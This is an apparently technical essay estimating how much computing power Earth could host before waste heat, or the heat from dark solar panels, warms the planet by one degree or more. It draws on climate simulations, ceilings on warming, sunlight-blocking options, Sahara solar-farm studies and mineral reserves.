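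ΔT = T₀ × {[1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A))]^(1/4) − 1}

For a small number x, the fourth root of 1 + x is close to 1 + x/4. When the added heat is small compared with sunlight, the formula therefore shrinks to

ΔT ≈ T₀Q/[S(1 − A)]

With S at 1,360 watts per square metre and A at 0.3, each added watt per square metre warms the surface by 0.30 K. One degree of warming takes 3.3 watts per square metre, or about 1,700 TW over the whole Earth, which is about 85 times present energy use. The short formula overstates the warming by 3% at 6 K and by about a quarter at 42 K.

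This calculation holds the atmosphere and the albedo fixed, but both would change as the planet warmed. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, for each degree of warming. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight, and clouds change too. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, includes these feedbacks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a best estimate of 3 K and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K. A doubling traps about 3.8 watts per square metre, so at the best estimate, one degree of warming takes about 1.3 watts per square metre, or 650 TW over the whole Earth. The likely range of sensitivities gives 480 to 780 TW.

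Other estimates for one degree of warming fall between 650 and 1,700 TW. Arnold (2016), in *Global Warming by Anthropogenic Heat, a Main Problem of Fusion Techniques*, uses a warming of 0.41 K per watt per square metre and calls it a very probable lower limit. At that rate, one degree takes 1,240 TW. Murphy, Gilchrist and colleagues (1976), in *The Impact of Waste Heat Release on Simulated Global Climate*, cite a 1976 calculation by Penner that 200 TW would warm the Earth by 0.27 K, which works out to 740 TW for one degree.

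The 650 TW figure is the better guide to eventual warming because it includes feedbacks. But it is based on the assumption that a watt of waste heat has the same warming effect as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, even though carbon dioxide acts over the whole planet and waste heat enters the air in a few crowded places. It also applies only after the oceans have fully warmed in response, which takes centuries. Any warming from greenhouse gases would be additional.

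### What 650 terawatts of heat would run

Each watt of nuclear electricity adds about three watts of heat to the Earth. Coal plants are no better, as Curtis and Lugauer (2025) note in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. A budget of 650 TW of heat therefore allows about 215 TW of electricity, 65 times what the world uses now. Producing that much would take about 215,000 large reactors, compared with a little over 400 operating today. The 20 TW that people already use for everything else would use only 3% of the heat budget.

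If all 215 TW powered computers like those at NVIDIA's Vera Rubin site, it would run 86 billion processors, about ten for every person alive. The table shows the peak rates of 4-bit operations this power would support at the efficiencies given in the opening section.

| Assumption for 1 K of warming | Heat | Nuclear electricity | Operations per second, Vera Rubin site | Operations per second, estimated bound for silicon |
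|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedbacks | 1,700 TW | 565 TW | 7.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 3 K per doubling of carbon dioxide | 650 TW | 215 TW | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10³⁰ |

Better power stations would help only a little. Reactors that ran hot enough to convert half their heat to electricity would raise output from 215 to 325 TW, and even perfect conversion would give only 650 TW. Fusion has the same limit as long as it makes electricity by boiling water. More efficient chips could still increase computing about 340 times for the same heat.

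If fossil fuels supplied the power, carbon dioxide emissions would become the limit before waste heat did, unless operators captured nearly all of them. Supplying 650 TW from natural gas would emit about 1,150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 30 times what fossil fuels emit now. Even if oceans and plants absorbed half of that, the concentration in the air would double in about six years, committing the planet to another 3 K of warming.

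### What climate simulations add

People release waste heat where they live and work, but a single global temperature averages its effect over oceans and ice sheets. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from a consortium of US universities, puts the average for 2005 at 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide, but at 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. In such regions, waste heat was up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

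*Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) put waste heat in the Netherlands at 4.2 watts per square metre, about what 650 TW would average over all the world's land. Wind now carries Dutch heat away over land and sea that release far less. If all land released as much as the Netherlands, the air blowing in would already be warmer.

Flanner and colleagues tested such patterns in a global climate model. They took each country's use of non-renewable energy, distributed it within the country by population density, added daily and yearly cycles, and released the heat into the lowest layer of air. They found no continental-scale warming from the heat released in 2005 or the heat they projected for 2040. The heat they projected for 2100, a global average of 0.19 watts per square metre (about 97 TW), produced continental warming of 0.4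 to 0.9 °C.

Balbi and Lingam check their equation against this work and find good agreement. The equation gives 0.36 K, and the simulation gives 0.44 to 0.54 K for the United States and western Europe. But they entered the heat flow for those regions, 1.2 watts per square metre, into an equation that holds only for the planet as a whole. The equation leaves out the wind, which cools a heated region, and feedbacks, which warm it further, so these omissions may partly cancel. With the global average of 0.19 watts per square metre, the equation gives 0.06 K. Arnold noticed the same gap with his own formula, which gives 0.08 K. These numbers can all be right, because the regions that use the most energy can warm several times as much as the global average.

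*Nuclear power to tackle climate change?* (Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner, 2019) provides a fairer test of the equation by simulating a civilisation that keeps growing on nuclear power. The model combines a detailed ocean with a simplified atmosphere. With energy use growing by 2% a year, waste heat reaches 0.201 watts per square metre in 2100, and the model's global average temperature rises by 0.086 K. For the same heat, the equation without feedbacks gives 0.061 K, and a sensitivity of 3 K per doubling gives about 0.16 K. The simulated value lies between the two, as expected, because the model's ocean is still absorbing heat in 2100, which delays the warming. In the model, this delay roughly cancels the extra warming from melting ice.

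Steiglechner's master's thesis, *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (2018), used several models and found that today's waste heat warms the Earth by 0.010 to 0.016 K. A tenfold increase added another 0.1 to 0.2 K. The warming was much stronger in the Arctic than elsewhere, and its pattern around the North Atlantic suggested that ocean currents had changed.

Waste heat can also shift the winds and so change temperatures far from its source. In *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming*, Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013) added 6.7 TW of heat to a climate model at 86 points in North America, Europe and East Asia where energy use is highest. These points covered 1.3% of the Earth's surface and accounted for 42% of its energy use. They ran the model five times for 100 years each and compared the results with a run without the heat. Winters became up to 1 K warmer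 in northern Asia and up to 0.8 K warmer on the Canadian prairies, while western Europe became cooler. The global annual average changed by less than 0.01 K.

The pattern resembled winter temperature changes that climate models had failed to explain, and Zhang and colleagues suggest waste heat as the missing cause. The match was moderate in autumn and winter (correlations of 0.60 and 0.52) and weak in spring and summer. They used one model and prescribed sea surface temperatures, which limits any change in the global average. Their results are also hard to reconcile with those of Flanner and colleagues, who saw no continental signal from waste heat at its 2005 level. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic heat release due to energy consumption*, found that present waste heat raises Europe's average summer temperature by 0.26 degrees. Model results evidently agree more closely on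 the tiny global effect than on which regions warm.

The only simulations covered here with hundreds of terawatts of heat date from the 1970s. Murphy and colleagues simulated two clusters of nuclear power stations at sea, each releasing 150 TW. In the first experiment, one cluster was southwest of England and the other east of Japan. The heat came to 375 watts per square metre over four cells of the model's grid. Parts of western Europe and the Soviet Union became up to 11 °C warmer and parts of the Canadian Arctic up to 9 °C colder, although the air over the clusters warmed by no more than 5 °C. Moving the Atlantic cluster to the tropics, west of Africa, changed the pattern and generally weakened it. The simple equation gives a global warming of 0.18 K for the same 300 TW.

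Those runs lasted only 80 days, of which the team averaged the last 40, and their model also prescribed the sea temperature. Averages over such short periods can differ by several degrees through chance alone. In 1972, Warren Washington added 300 TW of heat to a model, distributed by population, and saw changes of up to 10 °C. He got differences just as large when he removed the same heat, and again when he made a tiny random change to the starting conditions. Murphy and colleagues knew of this problem from Washington's experiment, so they compared their results with three control runs. At least the pressure changes near the Atlantic cluster were larger than chance would explain.

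*The Impact of Waste Heat Release on Climate* (Williams, Kroemer and Gilchrist, 1979), a follow-up with five experiments, found that outside the tropics, a small heated area disturbed the weather over a much larger one. The response was also nonlinear, so results for 300 TW cannot simply be scaled. None of these studies tested 650 TW over centuries with an ocean that could respond to the heat. If the heat is concentrated, one degree of average warming could bring much larger changes in some regions. Spreading reactors and data centres over many regions would probably reduce these changes.

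### How much warming is too much?

Proposed ceilings range from about 1,000 TW to more than 200,000 TW. They all come from much the same equation and differ mainly in how much harm counts as too much.

The best-known low figure comes from Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a book about microscopic medical robots. To work out how many such machines the Earth could run at once, Freitas set a "hypsithermal limit" of 10¹⁵ watts, or 1,000 TW, for all human technology. He based this "fairly liberal estimate" on three comparisons, not on a calculation of warming: the world's plants dissipate about 100 TW, climatologists had speculated that 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps, and Venus is an example of what far more heat can do. By the equation, 1,000 TW would warm the Earth by 0.6 K, or by about 1.5 K with feedbacks. A cautious society could reasonably stop there, but 1,000 TW is not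 a physical threshold. Freitas adds that people might insist on a stricter limit of 10 TW, which the world has already passed.

Balbi and Lingam consider two biological thresholds for warming. At 12 K, large parts of the Earth could become too hot and humid for mammals. Sweat cannot cool a body below the wet-bulb temperature, just as a cooling tower cannot cool water below it. When the wet-bulb temperature exceeds about 35 °C, the temperature of human skin, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats within hours. Physiology determines where mammals can survive, but how much uninhabitable land is too much is a value judgment. The other threshold, 6 K, comes from simulations of food webs in which the loss of some species drives others to extinction. It is less certain because it depends on how the modellers linked the species and on how fast the warming comes.

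*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* chooses 7 °C above pre-industrial temperatures as the acceptable limit on total warming and assumes that greenhouse gases will account for 2 to 5 °C of it. That leaves 2 to 5 °C for waste heat. With feedbacks included, 2 °C corresponds to 1,300 TW of waste heat and 5 °C to 3,200 TW, so the amount of computing the Earth can host depends heavily on past and future carbon dioxide emissions.

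Curtis and Lugauer replace the threshold with a cost that rises steadily. In their model of economic growth, warming of ΔT degrees destroys this share of production:

damage = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.0045 ΔT²)

That is under half a percent at 1 K, 14% at 6 K and 39% at 12 K. No single temperature on such a curve marks a limit, so the ceiling is the point beyond which another terawatt of computing does more damage than it is worth. The curve is rough, and economists fitted it to climate change from greenhouse gases. The model's forecasts are less useful, because they show waste heat alone causing 1 to 2 K of warming by 2100, more than ten times what Steiglechner and colleagues found.

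The highest limits involve the loss of the oceans. At 330 ± 10 K (57 °C), Earth enters a moist greenhouse, in which enough water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere for sunlight to split it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a higher "Kelvin Limit" at 373 K, the boiling point of water. With today's atmosphere, the equation gives 88,000 TW for 330 K and 220,000 TW for 373 K.

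Both numbers are far too high, because the atmosphere would change. Air full of water vapour absorbs so much infrared that the planet can send only about 280 to 310 watts per square metre to space, however hot the surface becomes. The Earth already sheds 240. If absorbed sunlight and waste heat together exceeded the maximum, the planet could not reach a new balance until the oceans had evaporated. That could happen at about 20,000 to 35,000 TW of added heat, or sooner if a warmer Earth also reflected less sunlight. This limit follows most directly from physics, although clouds and dry regions make its exact value uncertain. It is of little practical use, since heat stress would make much of the planet unliveable first.

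| Ceiling | Heat, atmosphere unchanged | Heat, with feedbacks | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1,700 TW | 650 TW | Choice |
| Freitas | 1,000 TW (0.6 K) | 1,000 TW (1.5 K) | Judgement, rounded to a power of ten |
| 7 °C total, leaving 2 to 5 K | 3,400 to 8,600 TW | 1,300 to 3,200 TW | Choice |
| 6 K | 10,400 TW | about 3,900 TW | Simulated extinctions |
| 12 K | 21,500 TW | about 7,800 TW | Limits of the mammal body |
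| 330 K (42 K of warming) | 88,000 TW | at most 20,000 to 35,000 TW | Physics of water vapour |
| 373 K (85 K of warming) | 220,000 TW | at most 20,000 to 35,000 TW | Physics of water vapour |

The feedback figures for 6 and 12 K assume that each degree of warming takes as much heat as the first. Climate sensitivity may well increase as the planet warms, which would lower these figures.

Balbi and Lingam's estimate of how much power a civilisation could use before its planet lost its liquid water is too low, probably because of a unit error. They put the limit at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure on which 1 stands for 10,000 TW. That range is only 300 to 1,000 TW, which would seem to support Freitas, but by their own equation 1,000 TW warms the Earth by just 0.6 K, far too little to lose an ocean. Their range can be reproduced by entering the sunlight limits as multiples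 of what the Earth receives, instead of in watts per square metre as the formula requires. With the right units, the formula gives about 1.2, or more than 400,000 TW. That figure is for a planet that starts at the cold edge of the region where water can be liquid, so it does not apply to the Earth either.

### Blocking some sunlight

If the Earth took in less sunlight, it could shed more waste heat at the same temperature. Balbi and Lingam list several ways to do this, including reflective particles in the upper air and shades in space. Freitas rejects giant sunscreens, arguing that they "would devastate global photosynthetic activity or climate" and do little to reduce the heat at the Earth's surface.

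This is wrong as a general claim about energy, because blocking sunlight can offset waste heat. Blocking 1% of sunlight would reduce the heat the Earth absorbs by about 1,200 TW, nearly twice the 650 TW that would cause one degree of warming. Each 1% blocked would therefore allow another 400 TW of nuclear electricity without further average warming.

A shade that blocks 1% of sunlight would have to be enormous, though not impossibly large. It could sit about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, at the point where a spacecraft can stay between the Earth and the Sun. It would need some 1.5 million square kilometres of material, roughly the area of Mongolia, and would weigh 15 million tonnes at 10 grams per square metre. Particles in the upper atmosphere could do the same with far less material by raising the Earth's albedo from 0.300 to 0.307, but they fall out within a year or two, so aircraft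 would have to keep replacing them.

The harm to plants that Freitas warns about depends on the amount of shade. With 1% less light, plants would grow at most about 1% less, and many would lose less than that because water or nutrients limit them more than light does. Offsetting the 21,500 TW of heat that would cause 12 K of warming would require blocking 18% of all sunlight, which would threaten harvests everywhere. Blocking 5% would offset 6,000 TW, about nine times the 650 TW ceiling, and would reduce plant growth by up to 5%.

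Rainfall depends partly on how the computers are cooled. Sunlight evaporates water from seas and soil, using about 80 watts per square metre on average. A 1% shade takes about 1.6 watts per square metre from the surface. If data centres and power stations used dry coolers, which blow heat straight into the air, the surface would not get that energy back, and worldwide evaporation and rainfall could fall by up to 2%. Cooling towers would replace the lost water vapour, and rainfall might even increase. But removing 1,200 TW by evaporation would take 500,000 cubic metres of water per second, more than twice the flow of the Amazon, so most of it would have to come from the sea. Changes in where the rain fell would probably matter more than changes in the total, since monsoons depend on the contrast between warm land and cooler ocean.

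A shade also removes heat in different places from where machines add it. It cools most in the tropics and in summer, and not at all during the polar night, while data centres and reactors add heat around the clock, wherever their owners build them. The average temperature could stay the same while industrial regions warmed and tropical oceans cooled. Zhang and colleagues' experiments produced temperature shifts of up to 1 K with almost no change in the global average. Freitas is partly right here, since a shade does little about the heat right beside the machines.

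A world that relied on a shade would warm if the shade failed. It could stop the reactors' heat at once by switching them off, a remedy that doesn't work for carbon dioxide because the gas stays in the air for centuries.

### Other ways to shed more heat

Removing greenhouse gases lets more infrared escape. Removing all the greenhouse gases people have added since industrialisation would offset 2.7 watts per square metre of waste heat, or nearly 1,400 TW. A world producing hundreds of terawatts could supply the energy for this. Current machines that capture carbon dioxide from air use roughly 7 billion joules per tonne. Removing 2,000 billion tonnes would take about 9 TW for 50 years, and would undo most of the increase even as the oceans released some of what they had absorbed.

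Going below the natural level would bring less benefit and more harm. Each halving of carbon dioxide would let the Earth shed another 1,900 TW, but halving today's level just once would bring it close to that of the last ice age, when many plants grew poorly. Water vapour is the strongest greenhouse gas, but if any were removed, evaporation would replace it within days.

Freitas calculates that an Earth without an atmosphere could release about 20,000 TW of waste heat and still average 288 K at the surface. He subtracts all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, which assumes that the bare ground reflects none. With today's albedo the result would be 77,000 TW, and the true value for bare rock and ice lies between the two.

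A less drastic idea uses the infrared window, a range of wavelengths from about 8 to 13 micrometres in which heat can pass through dry, clear air to space without warming it. Engineers have made surfaces that emit strongly in this range and reflect sunlight, which can make them cooler than the surrounding air. Ordinary soil and rock already emit well in the window, so at the same temperature these surfaces would shed little extra heat, and most of their benefit would come from reflecting sunlight. If each square metre of bright desert covering sent an extra 100 watts back to space, offsetting 650 TW would take 6.5 million square kilometres, about two-thirds of the area of the Sahara.

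To send more heat through the window, a radiator has to be hotter than the ground it replaces. At 127 °C it emits about 490 watts per square metre at the window's wavelengths, compared with about 120 for ground at 15 °C. After absorption in the air, perhaps 250 watts of the difference would reach space from a clear desert. Shedding 650 TW this way would take 2.6 million square kilometres of radiators, somewhat more than the area of Algeria. Even a light breeze could carry 1,000 watts per square metre from a surface that hot back into the air, so the radiators would need covers that block the wind and let infrared through. Releasing waste heat at 127 °C would also lower the theoretical maximum efficiency of a typical reactor from 46% to 29%. Computers would need heat pumps, because their chips cannot run that hot.

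The deep ocean could store heat for a long time. Warming all seawater by one degree takes about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules, or 650 TW for some 270 years. Pumping waste heat into cold deep water would delay the warming of the air by generations, but would do unknown harm to marine life and ocean currents. The heat would eventually return to the surface, and the Earth would still have to radiate it away.

All of these measures deal with heat that reactors have already added. Running the computers on sunlight would avoid most of it.

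## An Earth run on sunlight: how much power the ground can supply

Solar-powered computing adds almost no heat to the Earth where panels replace dark ground. In a bright desert, each watt of solar electricity adds about a watt of heat because the panels are much darker than the sand. That is about a third of the heat added by a watt of nuclear electricity. But solar power needs a great deal of land, unlike nuclear power.

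### From sunlight to electricity

Clouds and air reflect or absorb nearly half of the 173,000 TW of sunlight that the Earth intercepts. The surface absorbs 165 watts per square metre on average, according to Kleidon (2023), in *Understanding the Earth as a Whole System*, and reflects roughly another 20. About 185 watts thus reach each square metre, or 94,000 TW in all. The world's 149 million square kilometres of land receive about 27,500 TW of this.

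A panel rated at 25% efficiency loses about a fifth of its output to dust, heat and wiring, so it turns 20% of the sunlight that reaches it into usable electricity. If such panels covered all land, they would produce 5,500 TW. If all land received 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, as a sunny site typically does, they would produce 6,000 TW, about 300 times the world's present primary energy use. An ideal panel with two light-absorbing layers could convert about 46% of sunlight, and Kleidon puts the theoretical limit for any solar technology above 70%, which would give more than 19,000 TW from land.

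Existing solar farms produce much less per square metre of ground. A panel tilted toward the Sun collects more light but shades the ground behind it, so the rows need gaps between them. Bhadla in India, one of the world's largest solar parks, has a capacity of 2.2 GW on 57 square kilometres. If its output averages a quarter of capacity, it yields about 10 watts per square metre. The most densely packed large farms reach about 14, and the American farms described earlier about 8. Panels laid flat and edge to edge in a sunny place could yield 40 or more, but they would collect more dirt and be harder to maintain.

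| Step | Terawatts |
|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 173,000 |
| Sunlight that reaches the surface | about 94,000 |
| Sunlight that reaches land | about 27,500 |
| Electricity from panels covering all land | 5,500 to 6,000 |
| The same land at the density of present solar farms | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Panels could also float on the sea, which covers 71% of the planet. The sea is so dark that the panels would add almost no heat. But they would have to survive storms and salt, and much of the power would have to travel to shore through long cables.

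### Why wind and plants supply so much less

Sunlight also drives winds, rivers and plant growth, but little of its energy ends up in forms people can use. All of Earth's natural processes together generate about 1,000 TW of energy able to do work, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Solar, wind, and wave power*.

In *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere* (2020), Axel Kleidon calculates how much power is available to wind turbines. The atmosphere works as a heat engine that runs on the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles. It is inefficient because the winds carry heat toward the poles, which reduces the temperature difference that drives them. The winds receive about 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, less than 1% of the absorbed sunlight.

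Turbines can capture only part of this because they slow the wind. If the wind speed is v₀ without turbines and v with them, the power they remove over a large region follows

power removed ∝ v(v₀² − v²)

Turbines extract little energy when there are too few of them, because v stays close to v₀, or too many, because the air hardly moves. Extraction peaks when the wind has slowed by 42%, at which point the turbines take 38% of the energy supplied from above. A third of that is lost to turbulence behind them, leaving 26%, or about 0.5 watts per square metre. Over the whole planet, oceans included, that is about 250 TW. Kleidon later estimated that turbines on all land would yield at most two to three times present primary energy demand, or roughly 40 to 60 TW.

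A small wind farm in a good place can produce more than 6 watts per square metre, because fresh wind keeps arriving from the side. In a farm more than about 100 kilometres across, most turbines stand in air that others have already slowed, so the energy has to come from the air above. High-altitude turbines would not avoid this limit, because in simulations, turbines in the jet streams produced less than 0.1 watts per square metre and greatly disturbed the atmosphere.

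Photosynthesis worldwide stores energy at a rate of about 220 TW, but plants use much of that themselves, and burning the rest to make electricity wastes more. Kleidon estimates that bioenergy and wind each convert about 0.2% of sunlight into electricity, compared with more than 20% for solar panels. Panels are more efficient because they turn light directly into electricity, without first making heat. *Physical Limits of Solar Energy Conversion in the Earth System* (Kleidon, Miller and Gans, 2015) likewise concludes that solar energy has by far the greatest potential of all renewable sources.

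The other sources are smaller still. A review, *The Global Technical, Economic, and Feasible Potential of Renewable Electricity*, puts hydropower, geothermal electricity and ocean heat each above 1.1 TW, and waves and tides each above 0.11 TW. These are lower bounds, and the estimates behind them range over several orders of magnitude. Some of these sources could matter a great deal to particular countries, but only sunlight could supply hundreds of terawatts.

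### The heat penalty of a dark panel

Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on a patch of bright desert with an albedo of 0.35. The sand reflects 35 watts and absorbs 65. A solar panel placed over the sand, with an albedo of 0.10, reflects 10 watts and absorbs 90. If the panel is 20% efficient, 20 of those watts become electricity and then heat in a data centre, while the other 70 heat the panel and the air around it. Compared with bare sand, the panel therefore adds 25 watts of heat to the Earth, or 1.25 watts for each watt of electricity.

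In general, if G is the sunlight reaching each square metre, a_g and a_p are the albedos of the ground and the panel, and η is the efficiency after losses, the panel adds G(a_g − a_p) watts of heat and delivers ηG watts of electricity. Dividing one by the other gives

extra heat per watt of electricity = (a_g − a_p)/η

The computers' own heat does not appear as a separate term, because it is part of the sunlight that the panel absorbed.

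| Power source | Albedo of ground and panel | Efficiency | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on bright desert | 0.35, 0.10 | 20% | 1.25 W |
| Panels on bright desert | 0.35, 0.10 | 25% | 1.0 W |
| Panels on grassland | 0.20, 0.10 | 20% | 0.5 W |
| Panels replacing dark forest | 0.12, 0.10 | 20% | 0.1 W |
| Nuclear power | | about 33% | 3 W |

Less favourable assumptions can make solar look as bad as nuclear in heat added per watt of electricity. An open letter to the economist Steven Levitt on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2009) used a deliberately harsh case, with perfectly black panels on sand with an albedo of 0.50. Generating about 2 TW of electricity, at an implied efficiency of 15%, then added 6.66 TW of heat, or 3.3 watts of heat per watt of electricity. According to the letter, real panels are no darker than many of the roofs they sit on,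 and there they add no extra heat.

Balbi and Lingam get a much smaller penalty, (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s), where A is the albedo before the panels and A_s that of the panels. For the desert example it is only 0.28 watts per watt. Their formula has 1 − A_s in place of the η above, which is correct only if panels turn all the light they absorb into useful energy, so they call the result a lower bound. At efficiencies of 20% to 25%, the true penalty is 3.6 to 4.5 times as large. They also use the albedo of the whole planet, about 0.3, most of which comes from clouds. Panels on the ground do not darken clouds and cannot collect the light that clouds reflect.

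The atmosphere reduces the penalty somewhat. Dust and water vapour absorb some of the light that sand reflects, and clouds send some back down, so part of it would have warmed the Earth even without panels. In clear desert air, perhaps 80% of the reflected light escapes to space, which would lower the penalty from 1.0–1.25 watts to 0.8–1.0 watts. The reduction is larger where clouds are frequent.

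Satellite readings provide a rough check on the ideal case. *Satellite-observed changes of surface spectral reflectances due to solar farming* (Fan and Huang, 2020) reports that a solar farm in the southwestern United States reflected 20% to 25% less light than the ground had before. If that ground had an albedo of 0.25 to 0.30, the site now absorbs an extra 5% to 7.5% of the sunlight that reaches it. A typical American farm, producing 8 watts per square metre, converts about 3% of desert sunlight into electricity. The penalty at ground level would then be 1.5 to 2.3 watts of extra absorbed sunlight per watt of electricity, somewhat above the ideal case. Older, less efficient panels could explain the difference, but the estimate covers only one farm and relies on assumed values for albedo and output.

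Better panels could reduce the penalty below today's figure of about one watt per watt. At 46% efficiency, the desert penalty would be about 0.5 watts. Panels could also reflect the light they cannot use. Silicon cannot convert infrared light with wavelengths longer than about 1.1 micrometres, which carries about a fifth of the Sun's energy, and present panels absorb much of it as heat. A coating that reflected this light could raise a panel's albedo to perhaps 0.25 without reducing its output. The desert penalty would then be 0.4 to 0.5 watts, even at present efficiencies.

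### Simulations of very large solar farms

The simple formula gives the heat added to the planet but not where the warming occurs or how it changes the weather. Millstein and Menon (2011) simulated solar panels with a peak output of 1 TW in California's Mojave Desert by darkening the ground in their model. Afternoon temperatures there rose by up to 0.4 °C, and winds changed within about 300 kilometres of the panels. Averaged across the simulated region, the summer radiation leaving the Earth changed by no more than it normally varies from year to year.

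*Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016) simulated covering large areas of the world's deserts with solar panels. The panels cooled the land around them because they sent away, as electricity, energy that would otherwise have heated it. The deserts cooled by nearly 2 °C and cities warmed by more than 1 °C, according to Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015). The cities warmed because people used the electricity there, and this warming offset the cooling elsewhere.

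A solar farm can warm or cool its own site, depending on how much energy it exports. A panel with an albedo of 0.10 and an efficiency of 25% reflects or exports 35% of the sunlight. Bright sand reflects the same share, so replacing it with such panels does not change the site's heat. A less efficient panel would warm the site and a more efficient one would cool it. The exported energy becomes heat somewhere else, so cooling at the site does not show that solar power cools the planet.

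The most detailed results are for the Sahara. In *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulated covering 20% and then 50% of the desert with solar panels, using a model that includes the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and vegetation.

| | 20% of the Sahara | 50% of the Sahara |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 91 TW | 218 TW |
| Warming in the Sahara | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
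| Extra rain in the Sahara | 0.1 mm a day | 0.4 mm a day |
| Global warming | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The hot, dark ground draws in moist air from the ocean, and this air rises and brings rain. Plants then spread. They are darker than sand, so they absorb even more sunlight and strengthen the effect. A similar process helped keep much of the Sahara green until about 5,000 years ago. The new plants would also shade some of the panels, which in the 50% case could reduce the electricity from 218 to 189 TW.

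The tropical rain belt moves north in these simulations. Lu and Smith report in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* that the Amazon loses about as much rain as the Sahara gains. Tropical cyclones also become more frequent along the coasts of North America and East Asia. A solar farm could help people in one country and harm people in another, even though the global average temperature barely changes.

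Large solar farms could also affect each other's output. In *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential*, Long, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that covering 20% of the Sahara would shift cloud cover around the world, changing the sunlight available to panels in distant regions by up to 5% in some seasons. India and southern Europe would lose sunlight, while South Africa and Scandinavia would gain it. The researchers explain in The Conversation's *Gigantic solar farms of the future might impact how much solar power* that most of the global effects become negligible at 5% coverage. Scaled down from Lu and colleagues' figures, the output of even that area could be about 23 TW, seven times the world's present electricity use.

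These figures assume panels packed much more densely than in practice. A fifth of the Sahara is about 1.8 million square kilometres, so 91 TW is about 50 watts per square metre. At Bhadla's density, the same area would yield about 18 TW and cause less warming, because most of the sand would stay uncovered. Lu and colleagues compare world energy use of 18.4 TW to 8,000 parks like Bhadla, counting each park's output in full sun. Allowing for nights and clouds, the world would need more than 30,000.

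The changes in distant rainfall come from a single model with grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, and models often disagree about regional rain. This one omits the Saharan dust that fertilises the Amazon and the Atlantic. It also represents the panels through the desert's albedo, so it leaves out the heat released in the distant cities or data centres that use the power. Measurements at solar farms, which Lu and colleagues summarise, have found both warming and cooling. The finding that a dark desert warms and becomes wetter seems much more reliable than the forecast of drought in the Amazon.

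### Which materials would run short

A solar industry on this scale would also need enormous amounts of material. One panel designed for fast mass production is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Its two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick, are perovskites, a family of crystals that here contain iodine, lead, tin and caesium. The complete system also includes copper cables and transformers, steel towers, and batteries that store energy by turning rust into iron.

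The next table compares the material this system needs with world reserves, in millions of tonnes. Reserves are the known deposits that companies can mine profitably today. The last column gives the average power at which the system would use up each reserve.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
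| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, before output reached 100 TW. Seawater contains thousands of times more iodine than the reserves do, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to replace in quantity, but only the perovskite needs it, and manufacturers could probably switch to a recipe without it. Tin and nickel would last until about 500 TW and copper until about 1,100 TW. Including known copper deposits that are not yet profitable to mine would raise the copper limit to about 1,700 TW, which is less than a third of what panels on all land could produce.

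These limits apply to this design, not to solar power in general. Silicon panels need no iodine or caesium, although most have silver contacts, which manufacturers would have to replace with copper or another metal. Aluminium can replace much of the copper that carries current, and some types of battery use no nickel. Reserves also tend to grow when prices rise, because poorer ores become worth mining.

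The thin panels and batteries are meant to last only a year, so factories would have to recover nearly all of the scarce elements at each replacement. If 5% were lost each time, the system would need as much new material over 20 years as it took to build. Longer-lasting panels would avoid most of this loss, but they take more material and energy to make.

### Computing and land at one degree of warming

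With climate feedbacks included, 650 TW of added heat warms the Earth by one degree. At 1.0 to 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity, panels on bright desert could supply 520 to 650 TW for that much warming, or 2.4 to 3 times as much as reactors could. Dividing the electricity in the Sahara simulations by their global warming gives a similar figure, about 560 to 570 TW per degree. The match is partly luck, because the simulations include spreading vegetation and different panel efficiencies, but it suggests the simple formula is about right.

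| At 1 K of warming, with feedbacks | Nuclear power | Panels on bright desert | Panels on grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 215 TW | 520 to 650 TW | 1,300 TW |
| Operations per second, Vera Rubin site | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 7.3 to 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Operations per second, estimated bound for silicon | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 2.4 to 3.1 × 10³⁰ | 6.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Area of panels | | 9.6 million km² | 35 million km² |

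About 270 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Sahara, so a panel there absorbs about 68 watts per square metre more than the sand did. At that rate, 650 TW of extra heat corresponds to 9.6 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the entire Sahara. More efficient panels would produce more electricity from this area but cause the same warming.

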